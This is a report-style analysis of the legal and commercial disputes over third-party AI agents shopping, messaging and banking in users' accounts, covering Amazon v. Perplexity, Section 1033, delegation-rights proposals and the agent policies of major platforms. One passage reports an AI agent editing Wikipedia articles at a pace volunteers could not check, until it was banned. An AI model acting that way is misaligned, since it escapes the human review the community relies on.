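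*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, alleging that what Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit was inconsistent with what its own servers do. The panel limited its decision to the record before it, so new evidence about the servers could matter a great deal. Constantin also reports that Amazon is now relying on contract law instead of hacking law.

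Smith had noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its users accept. But if the customer is the one who enters the store, the customer also breaks those terms by bringing an agent. Amazon could close the account of a customer who used Comet to buy a cartridge, though it would then lose the customer's own purchases as well as those made through Comet. Amazon's notice to Muse users already relies on these terms.

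To win a contract claim against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity also made an agreement with it, as LinkedIn could with hiQ. Amazon might point to the accounts that Perplexity managed in 2024, or to Perplexity's alleged promise to keep agents out of the store. Otherwise, it could claim tortious interference, arguing that Perplexity wrongly induced customers to break their contracts with Amazon.

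The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists that claim among those the panel left open, along with trespass to chattels and claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's rules against circumventing digital locks. Trespass to chattels means interfering with someone else's movable property, such as a server. It is hard to claim over ordinary web traffic in California, where the state supreme court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that the plaintiff must show damage to the computer system or its operation. An agent that opens a few pages to buy a cartridge is unlikely to slow Amazon's servers.

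Amazon can also keep blocking agents by technical means. The ruling does not require it to serve them, as its treatment of Muse showed a few weeks later. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, told Bloomberg that apps which buy from other businesses should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", and compared Muse to food delivery apps that take orders for restaurants. Perplexity has so far defeated an attempt to treat its product as hacking, but it has not won a right to access Amazon's store. Whether users should have a right to shop there through an agent is a separate question.

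### Servers, schedules and stored passwords

The argument that the user is the one accessing the platform fits Comet better than it fits many other agents, because Comet's browser runs on the user's computer and acts on a request the user has just made.

Suppose the cartridge agent runs wholly on its maker's servers. The user types an instruction on a phone, and a browser in the maker's data center signs in to the retailer, reads the order history and places the order. The maker's computers now contact the retailer's directly, and the absence of such contact was the fact that helped Perplexity most. Cooley expects such agents to carry greater legal risk, and Wilson Sonsini advises makers to avoid direct connections. If a court found that the maker had accessed the retailer's computers, it would have to decide whether the access was authorized, a question the panel in Perplexity's case did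 not reach. *Power Ventures* still governs that question in the Ninth Circuit, so a letter from the retailer forbidding access could outweigh the user's permission.

Still, the location of the computer can't settle the question alone. A person can rent a computer in Microsoft's cloud and shop from it through an ordinary browser, and nobody would think that Microsoft had accessed the store without permission. An AI agent differs because its maker's software also chooses what to click, but Perplexity's software did that too, and Smith held that it was not enough. A judge who wants to hold the maker liable would probably have to rely on both the maker's software choosing the steps and the maker's computers carrying them out.

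A different problem arises when the agent acts some time after the user's instruction. The user might tell the agent on Sunday to order a cartridge whenever the price falls below $40, and the agent might buy one at 3 a.m. on Thursday. If the agent buys it through a browser on the user's laptop, Smith's reasoning still seems to apply. The user gave the instruction, and giving it early should not make the purchase the maker's act, just as scheduling a bill payment does not make the payment the bank's act.

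The argument is weaker for an agent that finds tasks on its own. In OpenAI's example, a Dot finds a lower price on a television and proposes a refund request. The user approves the request, but the agent may already have visited the store's price page without the user's knowledge. Smith described the Assistant as helping the user carry out "specific acts" and as unable to work without the user's direction. Ropes & Gray warns that the analysis may change as agents act with less direction. The CFAA covers only intentional access, so a court would also have to find that someone intended the visit. It might look to the user who turned the agent on, or to the company that designed it to search for such tasks.

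Judge Tung's key analogy fits better when the agent's maker stores the user's password. Perplexity could say that login details never reached its servers, but a maker that keeps the password and signs in from its own computers whenever it likes could not. Using a separate password manager changes little if the maker's servers still hold the signed-in session. Buy with Pro is an even stronger case for treating the maker as the one accessing the platform, because Amazon says Perplexity managed the Amazon accounts itself. If so, Perplexity could hardly have argued that someone else was entering them.

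These distinctions give agent makers a reason to keep the agent on the user's computer, where the platform has the most trouble detecting it. A maker that runs its agent from known servers and signs its requests makes the agent much easier for the platform to identify, but takes the greater risk under present law.

### The same argument in banking

It would be hard to argue that only the customer was accessing the bank through the old screen scrapers, because the aggregators' own servers logged in. American banking law, however, starts with the customer's right to information and then determines who may exercise it.

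Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, requires a bank to give consumers their account information on request, in a usable electronic form. The Act defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". Anyone who fits that definition can request the data as if they were the customer.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule of October 2024 treated a commercial app as the customer's representative only if it told the customer what data it wanted and obtained express consent. The app also had to promise to collect, use and keep only what it reasonably needed for the service the customer had requested. It needed fresh consent to continue collecting data after a year.

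Forcht Bank of Kentucky, the Kentucky Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, sued on the day the Bureau issued the rule. In *Forcht Bank v. CFPB* they argued that Section 1033 does not give commercial apps a right to customers' data. They interpreted "representative" in light of the words next to it, "agent" and "trustee". A trustee must put the beneficiary's interests first, and an agent in the legal sense owes a similar loyalty to the person it acts for. On this view a representative must be in a comparable position, as a guardian is. A budgeting app that earns commissions from the lenders it recommends has a very different relationship with its customer.

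A decent reply is that the word "representative" adds little to the list if a representative must have the same duties as an agent. Congress also told the Bureau to promote standardized, machine-readable formats for the data, which matter more to software companies than to guardians. But this point isn't decisive, because a customer might also want a machine-readable file to load into a spreadsheet.

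In May 2025, under new leadership, the Bureau told the court that its own rule was unlawful. The Financial Technology Association, a trade group for the apps, had joined the case to defend the rule. In August 2025 the Bureau reopened the issue and asked for public comment on who can be a representative, including whether the word should cover only people and firms with fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care.

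A fiduciary test would create problems for many makers of AI agents. A fiduciary generally can't take money from the other side of a deal unless the person it represents knows and agrees, and Meta plans to charge sellers fees for Muse. Meta would have to either accept fiduciary duties, which few consumer technology companies have wanted, or go without the rights of a representative.

Agent makers may also argue two different things about their role. Perplexity did well against Amazon by arguing that its product was only a tool and that the customer was shopping. A company that wants bank data under Section 1033 has to present itself as the customer's representative, acting in its own right on the customer's behalf. One company can truthfully make both arguments if its products work differently. When an agent in the customer's browser downloads a bank statement, the customer is arguably making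 the request, and the bank owes the customer that information however "representative" is defined. If the maker requests the same statement through its own servers, it has to qualify as the customer's representative.

The legal consequences also differ between shopping and banking. If a court finds that a shopper's agent is only a tool, the retailer loses a hacking claim but can still refuse to deal with the agent. If an app counts as a customer's representative, Section 1033 requires the bank to hand over the customer's data, but it does not require the bank to let the app pay a bill.

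## Should the user's permission be enough?

After Perplexity's appeal, Amazon can't easily treat a customer's AI agent as a hacker, but it can still block the agent. A customer who is allowed to order a printer cartridge may therefore be unable to have an agent order it. Several scholars think the law should give users a right to delegate, which would let an agent do in a user's account whatever the user may already do there.

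The argument goes like this:

- The user is entitled to do something in the account, such as order a cartridge.
- An agent that the user has authorized only exercises the user's entitlement. It doesn't need one of its own.
- The platform already accepts such orders from this user, so it needs a specific reason to object to the means.

Pattison and colleagues defend a version of this argument and compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient. The relative exercises the patient's right to treatment rather than acquiring a separate one, so a hospital that ignores the relative is ignoring the patient.

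"Third-Party AI Agents and Access to Platforms" concludes that there should be a strong presumption against blocking authorized agents, which it calls the principle of delegation. This presumption has two conditions. Under the principle of transparency, platforms must disclose how they treat agents, and agents must identify themselves and show who authorized them. Under the principle of proportional restriction, a platform may respond to a concrete risk by restricting agents, but it must use the least restrictive means that works.

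### What the right would cover

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a delegation right more narrowly, as an account holder's "revocable, identity-preserving, scope-limited, and mode-specific" right to authorize an automated proxy to use privileges the account already carries. The user can end the agent's access, and remains the retailer's customer while the agent acts. The agent can do only what both the account and the user's instructions allow. "Mode-specific" means that the right concerns only how the user places the order, and gives nobody a new claim on the retailer's servers or data.

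A delegation right differs from data portability, which lets users take their data elsewhere. A user could download ten years of orders and still be unable to have an agent buy a cartridge. It also differs from API access, which the retailer grants on its own terms, because it starts with the user's authorization. The retailer might still choose to honor that authorization through an API. Nor is delegation the same as account transfer, because the agent never becomes the account holder.

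Zhang and Xu exclude agents that get around logins, access controls or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to screen out software. That exclusion is sensible, but it would let a retailer put a CAPTCHA in front of every agent and then refuse any agent that solved it. The right would achieve little unless the law also limited the barriers a retailer may set up.

The European Law Institute drafts proposals for European legislation. Its *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making*, from December 2023, proposes that consumers should generally be able to use digital assistants unless a trader has good reasons to prevent it. Under the proposal, traders should not use technical means to impede assistants, and consumers should be able to challenge terms that prohibit assistants. Small businesses would not have to redesign their systems for every assistant.

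### What the user is entitled to do

The user's entitlement comes mostly from a contract with the platform. A retailer can argue that it offered the account for personal use, so the customer was only ever entitled to order a cartridge by hand. If the retailer is right, the customer has no entitlement that the agent could exercise.

Zhang and Xu answer that the usual terms of service rarely specify whether a user must act manually. This is becoming less true as platforms fill the gap with rules that favor themselves. Pattison and colleagues find clauses against bots and shared credentials in the terms of several large sites.

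A better answer is that existing terms can't settle a dispute about which terms the law should allow. If a retailer could dictate exactly how customers order, it could also require a particular browser or brand of phone. Personal-use terms have legitimate purposes, such as stopping a customer from sharing one subscription with ten friends or running a resale business from a household account. An agent that buys a cartridge for the user's own printer does neither. But if it also copies the user's paid newspaper articles to train its maker's AI model, it takes something the user had no right to give. Pattison and colleagues likewise treat such copying as outside the delegation.

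They use a similar point to explain why a platform may forbid users to delegate to other people. A friend who borrows a login may get something they would otherwise have paid for, whereas an AI agent would never have become a customer. This argument is slightly incomplete, because the agent's maker can benefit even if the software can't, as Meta would from its planned fees on Muse's sales.

The comparison with human assistants is more useful if it distinguishes between services. A personal assistant who orders a cartridge for a busy employer gets nothing from the retailer that the employer didn't pay for, so the retailer has little reason to object. An assistant who watches films on the employer's account gets something extra. An AI agent running an errand is much more like the first assistant.

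### Whether the agent only stands in for the user

Pattison and colleagues also compare an agent to a browser. They argue that a site shouldn't make access depend on which browser or agent the user has chosen. Perplexity used this comparison in court, likening its Assistant to Apple's Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout. As Smith recounts, Amazon replied that the Assistant acts autonomously, while an ordinary browser passively displays pages.

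Amazon is right that Safari doesn't decide which cartridge to buy, but a retailer has little reason to care who decided if the customer pays and can't disown the order. The European Law Institute would treat everything a consumer's assistant does as the consumer's own act, even if nobody expected it. If the assistant bought a $400 printer instead of a cartridge, the sale would generally stand, subject to the usual rights to cancel, and the consumer would have a claim against the company that supplied the assistant.

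In return, the supplier would have to let the consumer stop a purchase before it became binding, set the criteria for choosing products and turn the assistant off. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, the Institute published its final model rules in May 2025, and Article 6 also preserves consumer control.

An agent that favors sellers who pay its maker isn't simply carrying out the user's wishes. Pattison and colleagues would hold AI agents to the duties of loyalty, care and obedience that the law imposes on human agents. That seems right, but disloyalty mainly wrongs the user, so it is a good reason to regulate the agent's maker but a weaker reason for the retailer to refuse the order, especially if the retailer's own search results favor sellers who buy advertising.

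Speed is a more serious difficulty. A person might compare five cartridges before buying one, while an agent can open hundreds of listings. The user could have opened any one of those pages, but probably not all of them in a minute. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user. The platforms have an interest in reporting a high figure, but some increase is easy to believe.

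A limit on the number of requests would deal with most of this. Agents acting for users were also a small part of AI traffic in 2025. Pattison and colleagues cite figures from the internet company Cloudflare that show scrapers collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as these agents, so a retailer that wants to protect its servers should start with the scrapers.

Request limits don't help when goods are scarce. Suppose a thousand fans each send an agent to buy one concert ticket. No agent does anything its user couldn't do, but the fastest agents get the tickets and anyone buying by hand gets nothing. The European Law Institute cites ticket bots as an example of automation that legislation may restrict. In a ticket sale, the user is entitled to a place in a queue that people can join on similar terms. Cartridges rarely sell out in seconds, so a rule for tickets doesn't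 have to apply to them.

### Other people's messages and places meant for people

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a family group chat. The user is allowed to read every message in it, but if the agent runs on its maker's servers, the maker receives the messages too, and the relatives never agreed to that.

Zhang and Xu argue that account holders do not have the sole right to control their messages, contacts and group memberships. Their example is the dispute between the Chinese messaging app WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. This objection is much harder to answer than the one about personal use, because neither the user nor the platform can give the missing permission.

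The user's permission shouldn't be enough to let an agent with standing access pass on years of conversations with hundreds of people, most of whom will never know. Defenders of delegation can point out that people already forward messages, show them to friends and paste them into chatbots, and that senders have never had complete control over what they send. But people who share messages in these ways choose which ones to share, while an agent with standing access can pass on messages the user never considered individually.

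The user's permission may still be enough for narrower tasks. An agent can tell a friend that the user will be ten minutes late without reading the chat history, and it can summarize messages on the user's phone without sending them to its maker. A messaging platform could allow both tasks while refusing wholesale access. It should apply the same rule to its own agent, because the relatives' privacy matters just as much when that agent reads the chat.

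People may also want to know whether a friend or a machine wrote to them. Zhang and Xu mention this concern, and the European Law Institute would require disclosure at least where consumers could confuse a machine with a person. Labeling the message as machine-written would prevent the deception, though the recipient might still dislike getting it.

Some activities only make sense if people take part themselves. A member of an online grief support group is entitled to talk with the others, but it's hard to see how software could do that for them. A student can't delegate an exam for much the same reason. Pattison and colleagues accept that such groups may exclude agents, but only as an exception that needs a concrete justification. That requirement seems too heavy for a small support group. It makes more sense for a large platform that starts calling its shopping pages a human community to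 keep agents out.

Wikipedia is an intermediate case. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Anthropic's Claude, began creating and editing articles. Volunteers noticed it, the agent identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Anyone may edit Wikipedia, but this works only if people can keep up with the edits. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles, because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check new material.

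### Why the platform should need a reason

Platforms own their servers, and an owner can usually turn someone away without explaining why. American law also does not generally require a company to help its competitors. The demand for a specific reason to refuse access is therefore the most contested part of the argument.

Pattison and colleagues reply that platforms often present themselves as neutral forums, partly to avoid liability for what their users do, so they should also be neutral about how people use them. That argument suits a social network better than a retailer selling its own stock. A more general reply is that owners often give up some control when they let others in. A landlord, for example, doesn't ordinarily choose the tenant's cleaner. This argument is stronger for accounts that people depend on and can't easily replace, such as one holding years of messages, than for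 a small shop whose customers can easily buy the same product elsewhere.

A screen reader is software that reads pages aloud, often to blind users. Pattison and colleagues argue that if the law protects such user-side tools, platforms can't claim complete control over how people reach their content. But a screen reader leaves the choices to the user, and the law protects it largely because some people can't use a site without it. The comparison with AI agents is strong for someone who needs an agent because a disability prevents them from working through a checkout page, but it doesn't establish a right to use one for someone who merely finds shopping tedious.

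Ad blockers are closer to the ordinary case, because people mostly use them for convenience. Their legality shows that users may change how a page appears on their own computers. But many news sites detect ad blockers and won't show an article until the reader turns the blocker off. The comparison therefore supports a user's freedom to try an agent, but doesn't show that a platform has to serve it.

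If the law required platforms to give a reason for restricting an agent, the restriction would have to be proportionate. Pattison and colleagues would ask whether it advances its stated aim, whether a milder measure would work, and whether its harms outweigh its benefits. A platform could cite past incidents or safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to occur. It could restrict access to prevent fraud, limit server load or protect other people's privacy, but not on the basis of speculation or to shield its own agent from competition.

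Amazon gave the court one reason that would probably fail this test. It said in its declarations that Perplexity's Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, which could damage customers' goodwill toward Amazon. Smith found the evidence weak and the harm rather abstract. Even if the evidence were stronger, Amazon could take a milder step than a ban, such as warning customers or asking them to confirm an order.

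Someone still has to apply the test. Little changes if the platform judges its own reasons for refusing an agent, and if a court judges them, the agent's maker may wait years to connect. Zhang and Xu prefer to settle the matter in advance by protecting agents that meet a verified standard and letting platforms refuse the rest.

Agents that identify themselves are easier to block, so requiring identification is fair only if platforms must also have a reason for turning agents away. Pattison and colleagues suggest that on pages people may visit anonymously, an agent could prove that someone authorized it without revealing who.

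They would also require openness from platforms. A platform might secretly slow an agent down, so that the user blames the agent and switches to the platform's own. Pattison and colleagues think the US Federal Trade Commission could already treat some secret blocking as deceptive, if the platform implied that customers had full access and the omission affected what they bought. Openness would let customers find out which companies refuse their agents, though it would not give anyone a right to delegate.

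Marro and Torr (2026) doubt that platforms can keep agents out for long. In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, they argue that AI makes interoperability, the ability of separate services to exchange data and work together, cheap and "effectively unavoidable". An AI model can write the code that translates between two companies' data formats, a job that once took engineers weeks. It can also use web pages designed for people, so a company can no longer keep software out by declining to build an API. On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, the best agents' success rate rose from about 9% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with about 78% for people.

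"Unavoidable" is too strong. The WebArena sites don't try to exclude agents, whereas Amazon tried to exclude Muse. A company like Meta would also risk a lot by disguising its agent. Platforms can threaten users too. X's head of product warned that people who experimented with automated access could lose their accounts. Marro and Torr are more convincing about unidentified agents that individuals run on their own computers.

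A practice can be hard to prevent and still be wrong, but Marro and Torr make a useful point about the drawbacks of prohibition. A ban works better against agents that identify themselves than against those that hide, and harder CAPTCHAs inconvenience people too. They also concede that open access could move lock-in from platforms to the companies that make agents, which might favor services they have commercial deals with. A right to delegate would therefore be incomplete if users couldn't easily change agents.

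### Shopping, messaging and banking

The argument works best for ordinary shopping. The customer is allowed to buy the cartridge, the agent buys it on the customer's behalf, and the purchase affects few other people. Request limits can deal with excessive traffic, and special rules can cover tickets and other scarce goods. The remaining dispute is whether a retailer should have to justify a refusal at all. The case for requiring a justification is much stronger for a retailer that customers can't easily avoid than for a small shop.

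The claim that an agent only does what the user is entitled to do fails for messaging when the agent sends whole conversations to its maker. The user can read those conversations but can't consent for everyone in them. The claim is stronger when the agent sends a short message at the user's request or does work that stays on the user's phone. A platform that blocks even those tasks should have to explain why.

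In banking, the answer depends on whether the agent reads account records or makes payments. The records are mostly about the customer, although they also name people the customer has paid. Congress has already accepted part of the argument for letting agents read them, since Section 1033 counts an individual's agent or representative as a consumer. The customer is also entitled to make payments, and an authorized agent could make them on the customer's behalf. But a mistaken transfer can be much harder to undo than a mistaken cartridge order, so a bank can more easily give a specific reason for refusing. Whether that reason justifies a complete ban depends on how often agents make mistakes and whether spending limits or approval of each payment would contain the damage.

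## How platforms treat outside agents and their own

Several dominant platforms, most clearly Amazon, now give their own agents access to users' accounts that they deny to other companies' agents. But complete bans are less common than readers might assume from the dispute over Muse, and some platforms that refuse outside agents in one part of their business welcome them in another.

Platforms' policies fall roughly into four groups:

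- **Ban:** no outside agent may act in a user's account.
- **Partner-only access:** the platform admits agents it has chosen, usually under a private contract.
- **Degraded access:** outside agents can connect, but they get less data than the platform's own agent, or get it more slowly.
- **Open access on published terms:** any agent that follows the rules may connect.

### Amazon and eBay

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent in September 2026 after Meta declined its request to leave Amazon's store out. Amazon is also working to keep out agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*.

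Amazon's competing product is Alexa for Shopping, which combines Alexa with Amazon's earlier shopping chatbot, Rufus. Constantin (2026) reported in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that more than 400 million customers used it in the past year. It can update delivery instructions, answer questions about refunds and pause recurring deliveries. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to work with outside agents but wants Alexa to be the main one in Amazon's store. He argued that Alexa already has a customer's past purchases, address and payment details. This is convenient for customers, but Alexa's advantage is partly a result of Amazon blocking Muse, since customers could otherwise let Muse use the same information.

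Jassy also said that American customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who don't. People who place large orders may be more likely to use it, so the figure doesn't show that the assistant makes anyone spend more.

Amazon follows a different rule when its own agent visits other shops. In April 2025, it began testing Buy for Me, which orders products from other companies' websites for customers using the Amazon app. *Amazon's Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping* (Thompson, 2026) describes a related program, Shop Direct, which brings outside merchants' catalogs to Amazon and Alexa. In January 2026, independent shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon answered that any shop could opt out.

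One of Amazon's complaints about Muse was that Meta had not obtained permission to enter Amazon's store, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's own Buy for Me. But Amazon says it removes shops from Buy for Me if they object, whereas Meta refused Amazon's request.

Amazon has made deals with AI companies since it sued Perplexity, but none of the announced ones lets an outside agent shop in its store. On September 23, 2026, days after it blocked Muse, Amazon announced a plugin that connects its assistant for sellers to Anthropic's Claude. The plugin, which is in beta (Westmoreland, 2026, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant*), lets sellers run their Amazon businesses from Claude (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents*). This partner-only access costs Amazon little, because a seller who restocks through Claude doesn't skip any ads.

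*Amazon pilots ad services in ChatGPT* (Adams, 2026) describes the other deal, an American pilot in which Amazon places ads in ChatGPT. MediaPost's *Amazon Lets Advertisers Into ChatGPT Through OpenAI Partnership* (2026) names Delta Vacations as one of the advertisers. So Amazon can sell ads in OpenAI's product while it tries to keep OpenAI's agents out of its store.

As of November 25, Amazon and Meta had met several times to discuss ending the Muse block but had not reached a deal (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*). Two major issues were advertising and how Muse would handle search results. Jassy said in November that outside agents would have to offer Amazon a "fair exchange of value".

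These talks suggest that Amazon's refusal is at least partly commercial. If security were the only obstacle, an agreement on passwords and identification would be enough. But Herrera relied on unnamed sources, both companies declined to comment, and any negotiation between two large companies will probably involve money. The talks also cover how Muse would connect, so Amazon may care about security as well.

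eBay changed its user agreement in February 2026. The new terms forbid "buy-for-me agents", bots driven by language models and any automated ordering without human review, unless eBay gives permission. eBay presented the change mainly as an update to its existing rule against scraping. It had been testing its own AI shopping agent since 2025, so the new rule may protect that product. But eBay objected to outside software long before it had an agent. In 2000 it won a court order against Bidder's Edge, an auction-comparison site whose crawler made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic, as Pattison and colleagues recount.

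### Shops that admit agents

Walmart has gone further than any other large American retailer in setting rules for agents' access. On October 21, 2026, it announced Agent Profiles, a connection called the Agent Gateway and a set of terms for agents. According to *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026), Walmart creates a profile for an agent inside the customer's account the first time the agent shops through the gateway. The customer signs in with Walmart to approve the connection. The agent never sees the customer's card number, and its purchases appear separately from the customer's own.

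By default, the customer must approve every purchase, but they can let the agent buy within a spending limit, such as $50. Walmart would enforce this limit itself, allowing a $34 printer cartridge but not a $400 printer. Rijo notes that Walmart has not specified whether the limit applies to each order, each day or each month, so it is unclear whether the limit would stop repeated orders.

Walmart's terms forbid agents to go beyond what the shopper intends or to change the payment method. Walmart will block agents that break these rules, according to Sunil (2026), *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*. The company also limits what agents learn. If a customer usually buys sourdough bread, for example, Walmart will help the agent find that bread without handing over the customer's shopping history. This protects the customer's privacy and keeps valuable information from companies that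 compete with Sparky, Walmart's own shopping assistant.

For now, agent makers need an invitation to join the gateway's beta. Walmart already has links with Muse, ChatGPT and Gemini, so the largest AI companies are well placed to join. A startup has less to offer and may have to wait. Even a company that gets in depends on Walmart's continuing approval. Zhang and Xu argue that agent makers will invest too little in working with a platform that can shut them out afterward. That worry would mostly disappear if Walmart opened the gateway to every agent that met its terms and applied those terms consistently.

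Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, said the company will admit agents that identify themselves and the customers they act for, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). Home Depot is talking with Meta about how Muse should do this. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, a problem Home Depot expects to solve without keeping all agents out.

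Other shops sell through AI companies' products. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for buying inside ChatGPT, and Etsy was among the first to use it. Google followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it developed with companies including Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. Both standards are public, but each shop still decides which agents may buy from it.

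A Walmart executive said in March 2026 that shoppers bought about a third as often inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's own site. This gives some support to Jassy's view that shopping through outside agents is still not very good. Agents may also fail at shops that don't object to them, because PYMNTS reports that only 15% of merchants have product data that agents can easily read.

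### WhatsApp, WeChat and X

In October 2025, Meta announced that companies could no longer use WhatsApp's business interface to offer general-purpose AI chatbots. The rule took effect for existing chatbots on January 15, 2026. An airline could still use AI to answer questions about its flights, because the AI was incidental to its business. The rule excluded ChatGPT, which OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used on WhatsApp, while Meta's own chatbot, Meta AI, remained available there.

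Meta's main reasons were that it had designed the interface for businesses to serve their customers and that chatbots sent so many messages that they strained its systems. The second reason is plausible, but Meta could have charged for the extra messages or limited their number. In March 2026, under pressure from competition regulators, Meta said it would let rival chatbots back in for a year in Europe, for a fee.

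Meta excluded ChatGPT from WhatsApp while Meta AI was available in the same app. Messaging platforms can often cite the privacy of the user's friends and relatives, but that reason is weak here because ChatGPT was a separate contact that received what the user sent it and could not read the family group chat. This made it a relatively harmless kind of outside AI. Letting an outside agent operate a person's whole WhatsApp account would be much riskier.

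The Chinese dispute involved this riskier kind of access. In December 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of an assistant called Doubao on a phone made by ZTE. ZTE gave Doubao deep permissions in the phone's operating system, which let it read the screen and operate other companies' apps as if it were the user, without an API or the cooperation of the apps' owners.

Within days, WeChat logged out some people who used Doubao with it or warned them of an unusual login environment. ByteDance then turned off Doubao's ability to operate WeChat. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no special action and that its existing security measures might have caused the problem. Apps from Alibaba, including Taobao and Alipay, also restricted Doubao. ByteDance soon limited Doubao's use in financial apps and some games.

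Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, later criticized assistants that record a user's screen and send it to the cloud as unsafe. The objection is serious because WeChat holds private conversations and can make payments. But Tencent also has an AI assistant, Yuanbao, which WeChat users can add as a contact. Alibaba has commercial reasons too. According to The Next Web's *Court lets Perplexity’s AI agent shop on Amazon, overturning a ban*, it has built its AI model into Taobao so that customers can shop through it from start to finish.

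X has relied more on threats to users. In early 2026, for example, its head of product, Nikita Bier, warned users about automated access. The stated concern was spam and automated posting, which are old problems on X. X's owner makes the AI model Grok, so it also competes with the companies whose agents it discourages. Developers can still pay to read or write posts through X's official API, though X sets the price and decides what the API can do.

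### Slack and mobile phones

Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, restricted outside access in May 2025. Its new API terms barred companies from copying Slack messages in bulk or using them to train language models. It also limited new commercial apps outside Slack's official marketplace to one request a minute for messages in a channel, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, reading a channel with 3,000 messages takes more than three hours. Apps that a company built for its own use kept the higher limits.

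Salesforce's restrictions on Slack data are an example of degraded access. Salesforce said they would protect customers' data as AI companies sought more of it. It also sells AI search and agents that work inside Slack, and the restrictions hurt competitors such as Glean, which builds a searchable index of a company's documents and messages. Glean's customers could reasonably object that the messages belonged to them.

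In October 2025, Slack announced a new search interface and an MCP server for outside AI products. An agent can use them to find messages that answer a particular question without storing a copy of everything. For an employee who asks when a meeting is, this may be as good as the older access and safer. But it doesn't replace the complete index that Glean, a rival, would need to search all of a customer's software at once. Slack had already made Glean's main product harder to run when it offered outside agents this better way to do small tasks.

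Apple and Google control what agents can do on a phone, even when an app's owner has no objection. Apple keeps each iPhone app in a sandbox, so it can't read another app's screen or press its buttons. Apple justifies this on security grounds, and the rule is much older than AI agents. App makers can offer specific actions, such as ordering a coffee, through an Apple system called App Intents. In iOS 26, released in September 2025, Siri could use those actions, but rival assistants had no similar way to use them in other companies' apps.

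Android is more flexible. Its accessibility interface lets software read the screen and press buttons for disabled users. An AI agent could use the same interface to order a cartridge, but Google's Play store rules restrict apps that use it to plan and carry out actions on their own. Google has a good reason for the restriction, because a malicious app could use the interface to do harm. In February 2026, Google announced that its own assistant, Gemini, could carry out tasks such as ordering food or a ride in selected apps on some new phones. The restriction would be easier to justify if a rival assistant that passed a security check could get the same access as Gemini.

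Outside agents can partly avoid these restrictions by using websites instead of apps. Muse and Dots can operate a browser on their makers' servers, so the user needs the phone only to send the instruction. Using websites doesn't help with services that work only in an app, or with tasks that depend on what is on the phone.

### Why some platforms are more open

Advertising explains much of Amazon's caution. Amazon earned $68.6 billion from ads in its last full year, nearly 10% of its revenue, according to Herrera. eMarketer forecasts $83.34 billion for 2026 in *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Agents that skip the search results threaten that income. eMarketer also reports that Amazon argues it must filter out AI-generated traffic before charging advertisers.

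Walmart has less advertising revenue to protect than Amazon. It earned about $4.4 billion from ads in its 2025 financial year, a small fraction of what Amazon earned and well under 1% of Walmart's revenue. Share of revenue understates how much ads matter to both companies, because advertising is far more profitable than selling groceries. eBay also fits the pattern, since ads brought in about 16% of its revenue in 2024.

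Slack makes its money from subscriptions, so advertising doesn't explain why it restricts outside agents. Its owner, Salesforce, has an AI product to protect, as do Meta and Tencent. But platforms with their own agents don't always restrict others. Walmart has Sparky and still admits outside agents. A platform is more likely to restrict an agent that could replace something it sells, such as Slack's AI search, than one that brings it orders it would otherwise have lost, as an outside agent might for Walmart.

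Market share affects how many sales a platform loses by refusing agents. A customer who can't use Muse at Amazon may well buy the cartridge there by hand, because Amazon has almost everything and already has the customer's address. A smaller shop that blocks Muse may lose the sale. eMarketer points out that small retailers may welcome agents if they bring sales, even though agents could push them to compete harder on price. Walmart could also win customers whose agents Amazon turns away.

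Shops that already depend on other sites for customers have less to lose from outside agents. Many small Shopify stores find customers through search engines and social media, so an agent is another source of visitors. Shopify earns money from subscriptions and payments, which gives it a reason to help its merchants sell through as many agents as possible. But Amazon's customers often start their search on Amazon, and Herrera reports that its executives worry about losing that direct relationship.

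These explanations overlap, and there are few large platforms to compare. Amazon has a huge ad business, its own agent, a large market share and customers who come to it directly, so its conduct can't show which matters most. eBay also restricts agents, with a much smaller market share. Amazon's incentives may change. Herrera cites a 2025 Morgan Stanley estimate that agents could account for 10% to 20% of American online shopping by 2030. If that happens, a retailer that blocks outside agents will give up far more sales than it does today.

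### Blocks that platforms don't announce

The public record is most complete for announced policies and disputes between well-known companies. Pattison and colleagues warn that platforms often secretly block or degrade agents' access. When an agent fails to finish an order, the cause might be a deliberate block, a confusing checkout page or a mistake by the agent. Even in the WeChat case, where many users reported the same problem, Tencent did not accept that it had targeted Doubao.

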